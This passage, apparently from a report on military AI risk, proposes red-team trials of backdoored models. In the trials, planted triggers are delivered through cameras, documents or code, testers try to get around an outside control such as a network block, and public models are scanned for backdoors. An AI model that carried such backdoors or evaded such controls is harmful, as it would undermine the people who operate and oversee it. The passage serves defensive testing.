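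The most useful experiment would extend the blind tests proposed earlier to cover all the conditions at once. The team that planted the backdoors would also have to deliver the triggers through real cameras, documents or code. The program would use its normal checks and staff, and an attempt would count as a success only if it changed an action. If none of 60 independent attempts succeeded, the army could be 95% confident that the success rate for attacks of that kind was below about 5%. Six successes would suggest a rate of around 10%, high enough to justify expensive protections on any system whose failure could lose a battle.

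The army should run separate trials for detectors, summarizers and coding assistants, since a failure to fool a high-flying camera would be weak evidence about whether an attack through foreign text would work. Matsuoka also proposes enforcing one outside control without exceptions, such as blocking all outgoing network traffic, and having testers look for a way around it. If they repeatedly failed, the army could rely more on that control and less on finding every backdoor.

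These trials would show only how often tampering leads to harm. To learn how often anyone tampers with a model, Matsuoka recommends scanning a broad sample of public models with several methods and publishing the false alarm rates. A confirmed backdoor in a base model that armed forces already use would be much stronger evidence of a large risk. A survey that found no backdoors would be reassuring only if the same scanners had detected most of the backdoors that a skilled team had hidden in similar models.
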